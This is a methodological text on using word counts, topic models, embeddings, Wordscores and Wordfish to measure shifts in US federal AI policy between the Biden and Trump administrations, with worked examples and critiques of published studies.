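The US corpus is in one language, so one of their objections doesn't apply, but presidential texts are just as scarce and nearly as varied. Scoring with a large language model avoids the need to train a classifier on a handful of documents, but it doesn't make a speech comparable with an executive order.

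### From documents to passages

The first step is to find the passages about frontier AI. A person can read a few executive orders in full, but needs to search defence acts and hearings. The keywords have to include the terms used in each period. Biden's order regulated "dual-use foundation models", Trump's June 2026 order refers to "covered frontier models", and since September 2026 federal agencies have used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. A search for "frontier" alone would miss the central definition in Biden's order.

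Keyword searches also return many irrelevant passages. Hiray and colleagues tried to measure the House Energy and Commerce Committee's attitude to fossil fuels. They expanded four words to 100 related terms and retrieved about 160,000 sentences from over two million. Of the 1,000 retrieved sentences they read, 291 were irrelevant, some because they only named a committee or an official position. A search for passages about AI would likewise return sentences that only name the "AI Safety Institute". Reading a sample of the retrieved passages measures precision, the share of them that are relevant. To estimate recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found, someone also has to read a random sample of the passages it rejected.

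The next step is to remove boilerplate. Executive orders usually end with standard clauses preserving agencies' existing powers and disclaiming any new legal rights. These clauses make orders from different presidents look more alike than their policies are. Some disclaimers should be kept, however, because they carry policy content. The June 2026 order's statement that it does not authorize mandatory licensing is one of its most important lines on obligation. It is therefore safer to delete from a written list of stock clauses than to let a program remove anything that sounds legal.

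The next choice is the unit of text to score. Scoring whole documents keeps the context but understates shifts in the passages on frontier risk. If a share f of a document's words concerns frontier risk, a shift of Δ in those passages moves the document's average by fΔ. The defence act passed in December 2024 has more than 300,000 words, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, so even a ten-point shift in a 500-word section would move its average by less than 0.02 points.

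Single sentences, by contrast, can lack the context needed to interpret them. A sentence that requires reports on "covered" models is hard to interpret without the definition of "covered", which may be many pages away. AGORA's annotators face this problem with segments, since they tag each one without considering definitions or cross-references elsewhere. For orders and laws, a paragraph with its heading and the relevant definitions attached is usually a good compromise.

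Passage scores then have to be combined. If an order has 4 relevant passages that average 6 for concern, and a strategy has 36 that average 3, pooling all 40 gives 3.3, while averaging the two document averages gives 4.5. Pooling gives more weight to the office that writes more, so averaging within each document first is generally better.

Finally, each passage needs a record of its author, genre, date and legal status, so that later comparisons can match similar documents from two administrations and allow for changes in the mix of authors. Dates need care because AGORA has a field for the date on which a document reached its current status. An order signed in 2023 and revoked in 2025 would therefore carry the 2025 date, and a series that relied on the field would put Biden's policy in the first year of Trump's second term.

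### How preprocessing can change the result

Methods based on word frequencies also require preprocessing. Researchers typically convert words to lower case, remove punctuation, numbers and very common "stop words" such as "the", reduce words to their stems and drop rare terms. They may also count short phrases as well as single words. Each of these seven steps is optional, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to prepare the same texts.

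Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, showed that these choices can profoundly affect the results of unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without labelled examples. They argue that theory is usually too vague to show which choice is right. *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (2019) cites their finding that Wordfish, a model that infers a scale from word frequencies alone, is very sensitive to steps such as removing punctuation or stop words, which should not affect a text's political position.

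For policy documents, some of these steps remove political content. Common stop-word lists include "not" and "should", which are important for measuring obligation. Deleting numbers would erase the difference between the 90-day access period in a draft of the June 2026 order and the 30-day period in the signed text.

Denny and Spirling's software, preText, helps researchers see how much a result depends on the way they prepare the texts. It prepares the texts in 64 or 128 ways, measures the distances between pairs of documents under each version, and gives high scores to versions whose distances differ markedly from the rest. In a small demonstration with ten presidential inaugural addresses, removing punctuation made the results more unusual, while removing stop words made them more typical. The software's guide recommends choosing a version on theoretical grounds, then repeating the analysis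 with every combination of the steps that matter.

A researcher studying a handful of US executive orders can run all 128 versions and report how often the finding holds. If the June 2026 order came out as more cautious than the December 2025 order in only 70 of them, the apparent shift would depend too much on how the researcher cleaned the text.

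## Word counts, topic models and embeddings: measuring emphasis

The simplest way to analyze a set of prepared passages is to count their words. Dictionaries and sentiment lists do this directly, while topic models and embeddings detect broader patterns. All four mainly measure emphasis, the share of a text devoted to each subject, so a text that imposes safety rules can get the same score as one that scraps them.

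Two invented sentences illustrate the problem:

- Sentence A: "This order creates a duty to test frontier models for safety before release."
- Sentence B: "This order abolishes the duty to test frontier models for safety before release."

Any reader would place these at opposite ends of a scale of obligation.

### How each method scores the two sentences

A dictionary is a list of words that stand for a subject. A program counts how often they occur in a text and divides the total by the text's word count. With a list containing "safety", "test", "risk" and "hazard", sentences A and B each score 2 words out of 13, or about 15%.

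A common refinement, tf-idf, gives more weight to words that few documents use. In a collection of N documents, the weight of a word in one document is

tf-idf = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(N / number of documents containing the word).

A word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero. This is good for finding a document's distinctive vocabulary, but it gives "safety" the same weight in both sentences.

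Sentiment lists mark words as positive or negative. A typical score is (P − N) / (P + N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative words. If "safety" is positive and the other words are neutral, both sentences get the maximum score of +1. Adding "abolish" to the negative words would lower sentence B to 0. But it would also give 0 to "This order abolishes the exemption from safety tests", even though that order makes the rules stricter.

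Topic models need no word list. The most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), takes the word counts of many documents and a number of topics that the researcher chooses. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, so that

P(word in document) = Σ (topic's share of the document) × P(word in topic),

summed over all the topics. The software looks for the shares and probabilities that best fit the counts. The researcher then reads the most typical words of each topic and gives it a name. "Creates" and "abolishes" can occur in documents on any subject, so neither says much about the topic. Both sentences would probably belong to whichever topic contains "safety", "test" and "models".

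An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a passage. Passages with related meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²).

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The formula also works on plain word counts. Without stop words, the two sentences have eight words each and share seven, which gives a cosine of 7/8, or about 0.88.

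Embeddings can capture the difference between "creates" and "abolishes", but a similarity score may not show it. In a simplified embedding of two numbers, the first could represent the subject of safety testing and the second the direction of the change. Sentence A, which uses "creates", is (4, 1), sentence B, which uses "abolishes", is (4, −1), and the neutral phrase "safety testing" is (1, 0). Both sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the neutral phrase. Comparing them with "requires safety testing", at (4, 1), gives 1 for A and 0.88 for B, so B still looks like a close match.

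A researcher could also measure each sentence's similarity to "removes safety testing" and subtract it, which gives +0.12 for A and −0.12 for B. This crude measure of stance would depend on the embedding distinguishing the two directions, which the researcher would have to check on real passages.

### Positive words in congressional bills

Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan combined a topic model (LDA) with a sentiment list to study 204 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2021 and 2024. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025), Ha explains that the model had five topics: innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data governance, and healthcare. Ha used the sentiment list to rate each bill's tone, taking positive to mean that the bill presents AI as an opportunity and negative to mean that it stresses risks or harms.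 House bills were more positive than Senate bills, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans', which leaned towards security and defence.

The topics are a reasonable guide to what members of Congress were interested in. The tone is much harder to interpret because a word list doesn't show what the positive words are about. Sponsors tend to praise what their own bill would do. A bill to "ensure safe and trustworthy AI" through strict testing would score as positive, while a bill to remove "burdensome barriers" to AI would score as negative, although it is friendlier to developers. A list that includes "intelligence" among its positive words would also count each mention of artificial intelligence as positive.

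Another study discussed in the same episode shows how tone could mislead. Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado and co-authors read 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by whether they protected consumers, for example by banning algorithms that reject job applicants because of their names. Democrats were more inclined to adopt the consumer-protection bills, while the others showed no clear party pattern. The study covers different legislatures and mostly earlier years than Ha's, so the two don't contradict each other. But it would probably be a mistake to infer from Ha's result that Democrats were less keen than Republicans to regulate AI, since the opposite is more likely.

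Short texts make tone scores noisier. Ha worked from summaries, usually of 50 to 100 words, which may contain only a few words on the list. A summary with three positive words and two negative ones scores +0.2, and changing one positive word to a negative one moves the score to −0.2. Sponsors don't usually write these summaries, so some of the tone may come from the summarizer. Ha acknowledges that summaries can miss important details and that word lists miss context.

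### Comparing national strategies

Researchers have also used these methods to compare governments. In 2022, one team applied tf-idf, word frequencies and an automatic sentiment tool to AI policy documents from China and from the United States under Obama, Trump and Biden. Word counts are good at detecting the kind of change the team found in two Trump-era documents, which built on Obama's 2016 research plan but used "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" significantly more often than the original did.

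However, the statistical test behind "significantly" treats each word as an independent draw. Words by one author, like passages from one order, are not independent, so the test overstates how certain the differences are. Counts can also miss a change in how a word is used. International principles on "trustworthy" AI emphasize respect for human rights. In his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, Trump argued that adoption would "depend significantly on public trust", which treats trust as a means of getting AI adopted. The team had to read the documents to notice this difference.

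Another study applied LDA to 31 national AI strategies published between 2017 and 2021. The researchers chose three topics because larger numbers were harder to interpret, and named them development, control and promotion. They averaged each strategy's topic shares with shares from hand coding. By this measure, most EU countries emphasized control, while the US and Britain emphasized promotion.

The "control" category in the hand coding covers ethics, regulation, data and national security, and national security includes investment in military AI. Ireland's strategy, for example, had eight coded functions, two of them under control. Adding a plan for military AI would have raised its control share from 25% to 33% without any new rules for developers. The share is therefore a risky measure of how strictly a government wants to regulate.

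Very broad topics barely distinguish one government from another. Researchers at George Mason University ran a topic model on AI policy documents from 38 countries and found a "data and governance" topic in documents from 30 of them.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers scored 56 national strategies with x.Machina, a governance-mapping platform they co-founded. They rated each country's latest strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The method doesn't rely on keywords, so strategies with different vocabulary can get similar scores. They then grouped the countries into four clusters by profile.

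The clusters don't match the familiar American, European and Chinese models of AI governance. The United States is in a cluster with Brazil, Bangladesh, Sweden and Italy, while China is with India and Japan. Antoine and Chalmers reasonably conclude that the three models are a poor guide to what strategies emphasize. Governments in the same cluster may still disagree. The US cluster is labeled "Growth-oriented (Climate + Data)", but the US document in it is the 2025 AI Action Plan, which includes a promise to "reject radical climate dogma". The label describes the whole cluster, and the US climate score may well be low. Even so, any score for how much a text discusses climate would count that promise as attention to climate.

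The choice of document mattered too. Antoine and Chalmers note that using the same administration's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

### Scoring policies against a rubric

The most detailed study of this kind, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* by Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), scored policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. With advice from 24 experts, they wrote a rubric of 31 items, such as testing requirements and whistleblower protections, and weighted each item within its goal. They also chose 91 "model policies", including laws, bills, executive orders and individual passages of the AI Action Plan, and assigned each to one goal.

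The procedure cuts each policy into chunks of 200 words, with an overlap of 50 words between neighbours. An embedding model from Tencent turns every chunk and every rubric item into a vector. For each item, the program keeps only the highest cosine similarity that any chunk of the policy achieves. A policy's score for a goal is then

score = 100 × Σ (weight of item) × (highest cosine between the item and any chunk).

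Scoring a document by its highest chunk similarity lets a short passage on AI testing count even in a long defence act. But it also favours long documents, because they have more chunks that could score high. If the similarities of irrelevant chunks followed a normal distribution, the highest of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. Biden's 2023 order, at roughly 20,000 words, would have more than 130 chunks. The real effect would be smaller because overlapping chunks resemble each other. Carvão and colleagues did not test other ways of combining the chunks.

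They report that 73 of the 91 policies scored highest on their assigned goal, but counting from the scores in their results table gives 69. Both figures are well above chance, although the test is partly circular because the same policies helped shape the rubric. All 10 antitrust policies matched their assigned goal, but only 9 of the 20 safety policies did.

All seven Action Plan passages assigned to safety, including the one on biosecurity, scored higher on national security than on safety. Carvão and colleagues argue that such overlap reflects real policy, since protecting AI systems from cyberattacks serves both goals. That is fair, but the overlap makes the scores a poor way to tell whether officials in 2026 were worried about AI in general or mainly about hacking as a security threat.

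They also ran a topic model on the safety policies, and it was even worse at telling them apart. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws has almost the same topic shares as SB 53, a California law that imposes safety duties on frontier developers, even though the two take opposite positions on obligation. Eleven other documents, including the EU AI Act and an order on cybersecurity, also have nearly the same shares, so the model missed more than differences in stance.

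The rubric scores do separate the two, with SB 53 at 55.3 on safety and the order at 49.3. It is unclear how much weight to put on this six-point gap, because SB 53 appears twice among the 91 policies and its entry under industrial policy scores only 43.9 on safety. The two entries presumably contain different parts of the law, since the same text should get the same score. If so, the choice of excerpt affected the score more than the difference between a safety law and an order against state regulation did.

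Carvão and colleagues state that their scores do not distinguish promoting something from restricting or exempting it. A high score for testing requirements means that some passage discusses something similar to testing requirements, possibly in order to abolish them.

For a larger check, Carvão and colleagues scored 883 US documents from the AGORA archive and compared the results with those of two large language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. All three methods found broadly similar numbers of antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy documents, but differed on how many belonged under safety and how many under national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, since two scorers can each find 100 antitrust documents without choosing the same ones. Carvão and colleagues checked some classifications by hand against AGORA's tags, but don't report a rate of agreement.

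### Why the language models' scores were more concentrated

Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial language models to score one policy for each goal, using the same rubric. The models tended to give the main subject a high score and everything else low scores. The clearest case is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat their competitors and users.

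| Scorer | Antitrust | Civil and human rights | Safety and security | National security | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding method | 50.3 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 53.8 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
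| Kimi K2.5 | 83.8 | 45.0 | 11.3 | 0 | 2.5 |

Carvão and colleagues say the commercial models "flatten" the policy by missing its secondary provisions. But all seven scorers rank antitrust first and civil rights second, and all except DeepSeek, which gave three zeros, rank safety third. The scores differ mostly in how far apart the goals are.

Much of that disagreement probably comes from the scales. In the language models' prompt, 0 means "not addressed" and 100 means a central focus with enforceable mandates. Cosine similarity has no such zero point, and two legal texts will usually have something in common. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law from 1890, long before AI, scores 40.7 on national security and 36.1 on industrial policy under the embedding method. The Digital Markets Act scores 39.2 on industrial policy, only about three points higher. A language model score of 1 or 2.5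 may be more accurate.

The models may also have missed some provisions simply because the text was cut off. The prompt allowed up to 35,000 characters, and the Digital Markets Act is several times longer, so they presumably received only the beginning.

The embedding scores therefore can't serve as a ground truth for judging the language models' scores. Carvão and colleagues write that the comparison "does not imply superiority", although they recommend their kind of method for formal scoring. Finding out which method is more accurate would require experts to score the same policies on the same scale, and the study has no such scores. Language models do make errors when scoring texts, but a concentrated set of scores is not enough to show that they did so here.

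### What emphasis can show about a change of government

The same data include Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure and Trump's July 2025 order on data centre permits, a useful pair for comparing the two presidents. Trump's order scores lower on all five goals, including industrial policy, its main subject. Its safety and security score is 8.4 points lower, only slightly more than the average drop of 6.9 points, so it is weak evidence of the expected retreat from safety. Biden's order is several times longer, which probably explains part of the general drop. Comparing excerpts of equal length, or each goal's score with the document's own average, would be safer than comparing raw scores.

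Topic models can account for some of these differences. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a dissertation on more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, uses a structural topic model. In this kind of model, the share of a document given to each topic can vary with facts such as the document's date or its author's party. A researcher could use one to estimate how the subjects of federal documents changed between administrations while holding genre constant, though the estimates would be rough because there are only a few presidential orders.

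A rise or fall in safety language after a change of government is hard to interpret. It may rise because an order that repeals a testing rule has to describe the rule, or fall because officials stop discussing a policy once it is settled. A new subject is easier to interpret. If federal documents began to devote whole paragraphs to models escaping human control, after a year without any, officials would at least have started to consider the possibility worth addressing.

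Counting terms from separate lists for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would be enough to track attention to each kind of harm. The counts would help decide between the two readings of the 2026 turn, but would not show whether the rules about those harms were voluntary or mandatory.

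## Wordscores: placing texts between two known examples

Wordscores tries to identify the side a document takes, which word counts miss, by comparing the document with examples. The researcher chooses a few texts whose positions are already known, and a program works out which words are typical of each. It then places other texts according to the words they use.

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced the method and tested it mainly on party manifestos. It called the known examples "reference" texts and all others "virgin" texts. The method became popular because it takes little labor: nobody has to write a dictionary or even understand the language. *Validating Wordscores* (Bruinsma and Gemenis, 2019) counted 156 analyses that used it between 2003 and 2017. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) now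 classes it as early work and large language models as the most advanced approach. Wordscores is still worth learning because a reader can check every step by hand and some of its problems recur in newer methods.

### Scoring a text step by step

In an invented example, the two reference texts are an older executive order and a newer plan. The researcher scores the order −1, for the cautious end of the scale, and the plan +1.

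The program first measures how often each word occurs in each reference. Let F_wr be the relative frequency of word w in reference r. If we come across the word w and know only that it is from one of the references, the probability that we are reading reference r is

P_wr = F_wr / Σ_r F_wr.

The score of the word is the average of the reference scores, weighted by these probabilities:

S_w = Σ_r P_wr A_r,

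where A_r is the score the researcher assigned to reference r. Three words show how this works.

| Word | Uses per 1,000 words, order | Uses per 1,000 words, plan | Probability of order | Probability of plan | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.6 |
| innovation | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| security | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A new text v gets the average score of its words:

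S_v = Σ_w F_wv S_w,

where F_wv is the word's share of the scored words in the new text. Words that appear in none of the references have no score, so the program skips them. If 30% of the scored words are "safety", 20% are "innovation" and 50% are "security", the result is

0.30 × (−0.6) + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0 = −0.08.

Laver and colleagues also gave each text a standard error, which earlier methods of this kind had lacked. It depends on how widely the word scores vary within the text:

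V_v = Σ_w F_wv (S_w − S_v)², and standard error = √V_v / √N_v,

where N_v is the number of scored words. Here V_v is about 0.15. With 100 scored words the standard error is 0.039, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0. With 1,000 words the error falls to 0.012.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats words as independent. *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* (Perry and Benoit, 2017) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole sentences instead. Neither method accounts for uncertainty about whether the researcher chose the right reference texts or scored them correctly.

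### What −0.08 means

A score of −0.08 is near the middle of the scale, but the two references also score far from their assigned −1 and +1 when we score them with the same three words, as though they were new texts. The order gets −0.27 and the plan gets +0.15, because each also contains words typical of the other.

The bunching is worse in real documents. Perry and Benoit compared speeches by government and opposition leaders in an Irish parliamentary debate and found no significant difference in use for over 95% of the words. Words that both sides use pull every text's score towards the centre. In the original British test, the reference texts had assigned scores from 5.35 to 17.21, but the raw scores of the three new manifestos were 10.22, 10.40 and 10.74.

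Laver and colleagues dealt with this by stretching the new scores until they were as spread out as the reference scores:

S*_v = (S_v − S̄) × (SD_ref / SD_new) + S̄,

where S̄ is the average raw score of the new texts, and SD_ref and SD_new are the standard deviations of the two sets. The position of each new text therefore depends on which other new texts the researcher happens to include.

The formula gives absurd results when there are few new texts. If two new texts have raw scores of −0.08 and +0.02, it moves them to −1.03 and +0.97. With references at −1 and +1, it places any two new texts exactly two points apart unless their raw scores are identical. A researcher who compared Trump's orders of December 2025 and June 2026 this way would find a gap as wide as the whole scale, however small the difference in their raw scores.

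Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg proposed a different stretch, which fixes the scale at the references:

S**_v = A₁ + (S_v − S₁) × (A₂ − A₁) / (S₂ − S₁),

where S₁ and S₂ are the raw scores of the two references. The order returns to −1 and the plan to +1, and the two new texts land at −0.09 and +0.38. Adding a third new text would not move them.

Benoit and Laver (2007), in *Compared to What?*, welcomed the alternative but noted that their own rescaling had never been essential to the method. Martin and Vanberg, in *Reply to Benoit and Laver*, agreed that researchers should look at the raw scores first. The choice between raw and rescaled scores can still reverse a finding. The raw score of the Liberal Democrats rose from 9.98 in 1992 to 10.22 in 1997, a small move to the right. The original method showed a clear move to the left, from an assigned score of 8.21 in 1992 to a rescaled score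 of 5.00 in 1997. Political scientists surveyed in both years also saw a move to the left, from 8.21 to 5.77. Martin and Vanberg acknowledged this but replied that the raw scores, which both sides preferred, showed a move to the right.

The raw comparison may itself be misleading, because the word scores come from the references. A word found only in the 1992 Conservative manifesto gets the full Conservative score and pushes that manifesto outward, but a later Conservative manifesto may not use the word. New texts should therefore look more moderate than references even when nobody has moved. All three British parties moved towards the centre in raw score between 1992 and 1997. An online tutorial, *Wordscores*, runs the method on five British parties with 2001 manifestos as references. After Martin and Vanberg's rescaling, the 2001 texts span 4.9 points and the 2005 texts only 1.4, with all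 five parties closer to the middle. Some of that may be real convergence, but a tracker that compared later AI policies with its own references could report moderation that never happened, so it is safer to compare new texts with one another.

### The original tests

Laver and colleagues used the 1992 manifestos of the three main British parties as references. The assigned scores came from a survey of political scientists, who had placed the parties on a scale from raising spending on public services to cutting taxes. The program then scored 5,299 words and used them to place the 1997 manifestos.

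Britain was a good test because Labour had moved to the centre since the reference texts were written and changed places with the Liberal Democrats. The rescaled scores for 1997 were 5.0 for the Liberal Democrats, 9.2 for Labour and 17.2 for the Conservatives. Experts surveyed that year gave 5.8, 10.3 and 15.1, so the method found the new order even though those texts reflected the old one.

They repeated the exercise for five Irish parties and for social policy, and compared the results with those of human coders and a dictionary program. The table shows each method's average distance from the 1997 expert survey in standard deviations, so lower is better.

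| | Wordscores | Hand coding | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, economic policy | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Ireland, economic policy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Britain, social policy | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ireland, social policy | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Wordscores did best on social policy, where the older methods had performed poorly, and worst on Irish economic policy. Most of the Irish reference texts were short, and the 1997 manifestos contained 4,188 words that did not appear in the references, nearly as many as the 4,279 words with scores. One small party's estimate had an uncertainty interval of 0 to 7.6 on a scale of 1 to 20.

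They also scored speeches from a 1991 Irish confidence debate, which is closer to the AI case because no survey supplied the reference scores. They assumed scores of +1 for the prime minister's speech and −1 for those of two opposition leaders. As expected, government ministers came out as the most supportive group. Yet all 55 new speeches had negative raw scores, between −0.41 and −0.25. With one reference at +1 and two at −1, a word that all three use at the same rate scores −0.33, so the neutral point is −0.33 instead of zero. Using two Biden orders and one Trump plan as references would also shift the neutral point away from zero.

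### Criticism and replies

Lowe (2008), in *Understanding Wordscores*, objected that the method had no statistical model behind it. Without an account of how an author's position affects their choice of words, researchers cannot tell what they are assuming or check whether it fits their texts. Lowe argued that the wrongly scaled scores were a symptom of deeper problems. The paper shows that Wordscores approximates correspondence analysis, an older technique for finding the main dimensions in a table of counts, and that correspondence analysis approximates a proper statistical model. Where these approximations fail, the scores can be biased. Lowe's own software includes the original version of Wordscores for "historical interest" and for repeating older analyses, according to its manual, *Package 'austin'* (2024).

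Perry and Benoit supplied a model nine years later, and Benoit was one of the method's inventors. They imagine a speaker who switches between two modes, choosing words like the first reference in one and like the second reference in the other. The probability that the next word is v is then

P(v) = θ₁p₁ᵥ + θ₂p₂ᵥ,

where p₁ᵥ and p₂ᵥ are the word's frequencies in the references, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of time the speaker spends in each mode. The program looks for the shares that best explain the text. For the invented example it finds about 55% order and 45% plan. The difference of −0.10 is close to the −0.09 that Martin and Vanberg's formula gives.

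Perry and Benoit explain that agreement by proving that the rescaled Wordscores result is the first step in fitting their model, starting from an even split. The two methods give nearly the same results for texts near the middle but can differ towards the ends. This is a good answer to the criticism that Wordscores has no theory, but it also shows how strongly the method assumes that a new text is a blend of the two references. A policy document about a problem that neither reference discusses does not fit that assumption.

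Wordscores has a mixed record in practice. *Estimating policy positions using political texts* (Klemmensen, Hobolt and Hansen, 2007) applied it to Danish manifestos and government speeches from 1945 to 2005. The paper reported estimates largely similar to those of other methods and a plausible series of government positions over time, which is what a tracker needs. But Bruinsma and Gemenis found in the same results that Wordscores had agreed less well with expert surveys than the hand-coded Manifesto Project had.

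They also recount an earlier test by Budge and Pennings, in which Wordscores found almost no change in British parties' positions over time where the Manifesto Project showed movement. Benoit and Laver replied that the critics had merged several manifestos into single references and that the Manifesto Project was a dubious benchmark. The first reply is persuasive, since a reference built from several elections blurs the changes between them. The second is awkward for the Danish study, because Wordscores did worse there than a benchmark that Wordscores' own defenders distrust.

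Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, in *Computers, coders, and voters* (2015), estimated 254 party positions from 33 elections and concluded that automated methods can give valid results if the texts are good enough. Bruinsma and Gemenis ran a harder test on 117 parties in 23 countries. They used manifestos from the 2004 European Parliament elections as references to place those from 2009 on four dimensions. They compared the results with other measures using a concordance correlation, which falls when two sets of scores differ in level or rank parties differently. On the left-right dimension, Wordscores' correlations with the other measures were between 0.2 and 0.55, while those measures agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.87. Wordscores was also poor at predicting which group a party would join in the European Parliament.

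Bruinsma and Gemenis knowingly kept some short pamphlets and off-topic sections in their collection because they expected other researchers to use it as it stood. This probably made Wordscores perform worse, but quick judgements by coders who had read the same manifestos did much better. The method seems to work with long, similar documents from one country and to fail when the documents are uneven. The US record on frontier AI, with its few orders, plans and speeches, looks more like an uneven collection.

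### Choosing references for AI policy

Laver and colleagues advise choosing references that span the dimension being measured and contain many different words. Their one firm rule is that the researcher must know where the references stand on that dimension. Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Trump's AI Action Plan seem a natural pair because they are long, well known and far apart in outlook. They clearly differ on obligation but are less clearly opposite on concern, since the plan also recommends testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

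Changing the assigned scores would not solve this. Laver and colleagues count it as an advantage that a researcher can switch to a new dimension in seconds by giving the references new scores. With five Irish references this worked, and one party came out right-wing on the economy but fairly liberal on social questions. With only two references the formula for a word score reduces to

S_w = A₁ + (A₂ − A₁) P_w₂,

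where P_w₂ is the probability of the second reference. Whatever scores the researcher assigns, the texts keep the same order or reverse it completely. Scores for concern, obligation and pace would be the same numbers under different labels. Separating them takes at least three references that differ in more than one way, such as a text that expresses grave concern but asks only for voluntary measures.

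Differences in genre cause more trouble. Laver and colleagues found that manifestos and speeches use such different vocabularies that neither should serve as a reference for the other. Biden's document is an order and Trump's is a strategy, so legal phrases would count as cautious, and a Trump order could look closer to Biden's simply because it is an order. Suppose words such as "hereby" appear only in Biden's order and therefore score −1. If they made up a tenth of the scored words in our new text, its raw score would fall from −0.08 to about −0.17.

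The method also needs words that signal a position in the debate at hand. Laver and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of "choice", a word that in British arguments over schools and health care came mostly from people who wanted more of it. Their opponents seldom called for less choice and talked about planning instead. AI speeches often follow this pattern. Vance, for example, spoke of opportunity where others spoke of safety. Legal texts fit it less well, because every mention of a safety test moves the score towards the cautious end, even in an order that abolishes the test.

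### Why the scale cannot prove that the administrations differ

Suppose a researcher uses the order and the plan as references and reports that the program places Biden at −1 and Trump at +1. The result is worthless as evidence, because the researcher supplied it. Even the raw scores cannot contradict the assumption. With references at −1 and +1, Perry and Benoit's formulas imply that the raw gap between them is

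S₂ − S₁ = Σ_v (p₂ᵥ − p₁ᵥ)² / (p₁ᵥ + p₂ᵥ).

Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the gap is positive unless the two texts use every word equally often. Even two cookery books would come out in the assigned order. Laver and colleagues acknowledged that word scores provide no new information about the reference texts.

The circularity extends to other documents by the same governments. A second Biden order would probably score below zero even on a subject where the two presidents agreed, because it would share drafters and favourite phrases with the first. Averaging ten documents from each administration would make the gap look better established, but the gap would be no more informative about frontier risk.

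The scale could still help to compare later texts with each other, such as Trump's orders of December 2025 and June 2026, because much of the effect of style cancels out. If the June order scored closer to Biden's, its language would have moved in that direction. The researcher would then have to rule out a change of subject, since Biden's order covers cybersecurity at length and the December order is about state laws. Comparing only the passages on what developers must do would help, but it would leave few words to score. If each order had 300 scored words and the same spread as the invented example, a difference of less than about 0.3 on the rescaled range from −1 to +1 could be noise, even before allowing for words that cluster. New official terms would have no score.

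A placebo test would show how much to trust such a result. The researcher picks two texts by the same president that take the same position, assigns them −1 and +1 anyway, and rescores the December and June orders. If many such pairs separate the two orders as widely as the real references do, the original gap is weak evidence that the position changed.

To test whether the administrations differ, the researcher needs reference texts that come from neither. These could be two bills from the same session of Congress, one requiring safety tests before release and the other forbidding such requirements. Ideally, their sponsors would belong to the same party, so that the scale doesn't just measure partisan language. Biden's order and Trump's plan would then both be new texts, and Wordscores could score either one higher or give them similar scores. Bills are written somewhat differently from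 orders and strategies, so some of the genre problem would remain, but the result could at least contradict the researcher's expectation.

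## Wordfish: inferring the scale from the texts alone

Wordfish needs no reference texts. The researcher supplies documents without assigning them positions, and the program finds the one dimension that best accounts for the differences in their word frequencies. This avoids the circularity of a Wordscores scale built on Biden's order and Trump's plan. Wordfish doesn't assume that the two administrations differ, so it could give them similar positions. But the researcher can't specify what the dimension measures, and has to work out afterwards whether it has anything to do with frontier AI risk.

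### The model

Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch introduced the method in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts* (2008). It treats the number of times word j occurs in text i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The mean of the distribution is

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ).

The term αᵢ accounts for the length of the text, since a long text contains more of every word. The term ψⱼ measures how common the word is in general, so it is high for "the". The term ωᵢ is the position of the text, which we want to estimate. The weight βⱼ measures how strongly the use of the word depends on that position. A word with a positive weight becomes more common towards the positive end of the scale, and a word with a weight of zero is equally common at every position.

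The table gives the expected counts of three words when α = 0 and ψ = 2.

| Weight of the word (β) | Text at −1 | Text at 0 | Text at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

Doubling a text's length raises α by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and doubles every count. The first word is still 2.7 times as common at +1 as at −1, so length alone does not change a text's position on the scale.

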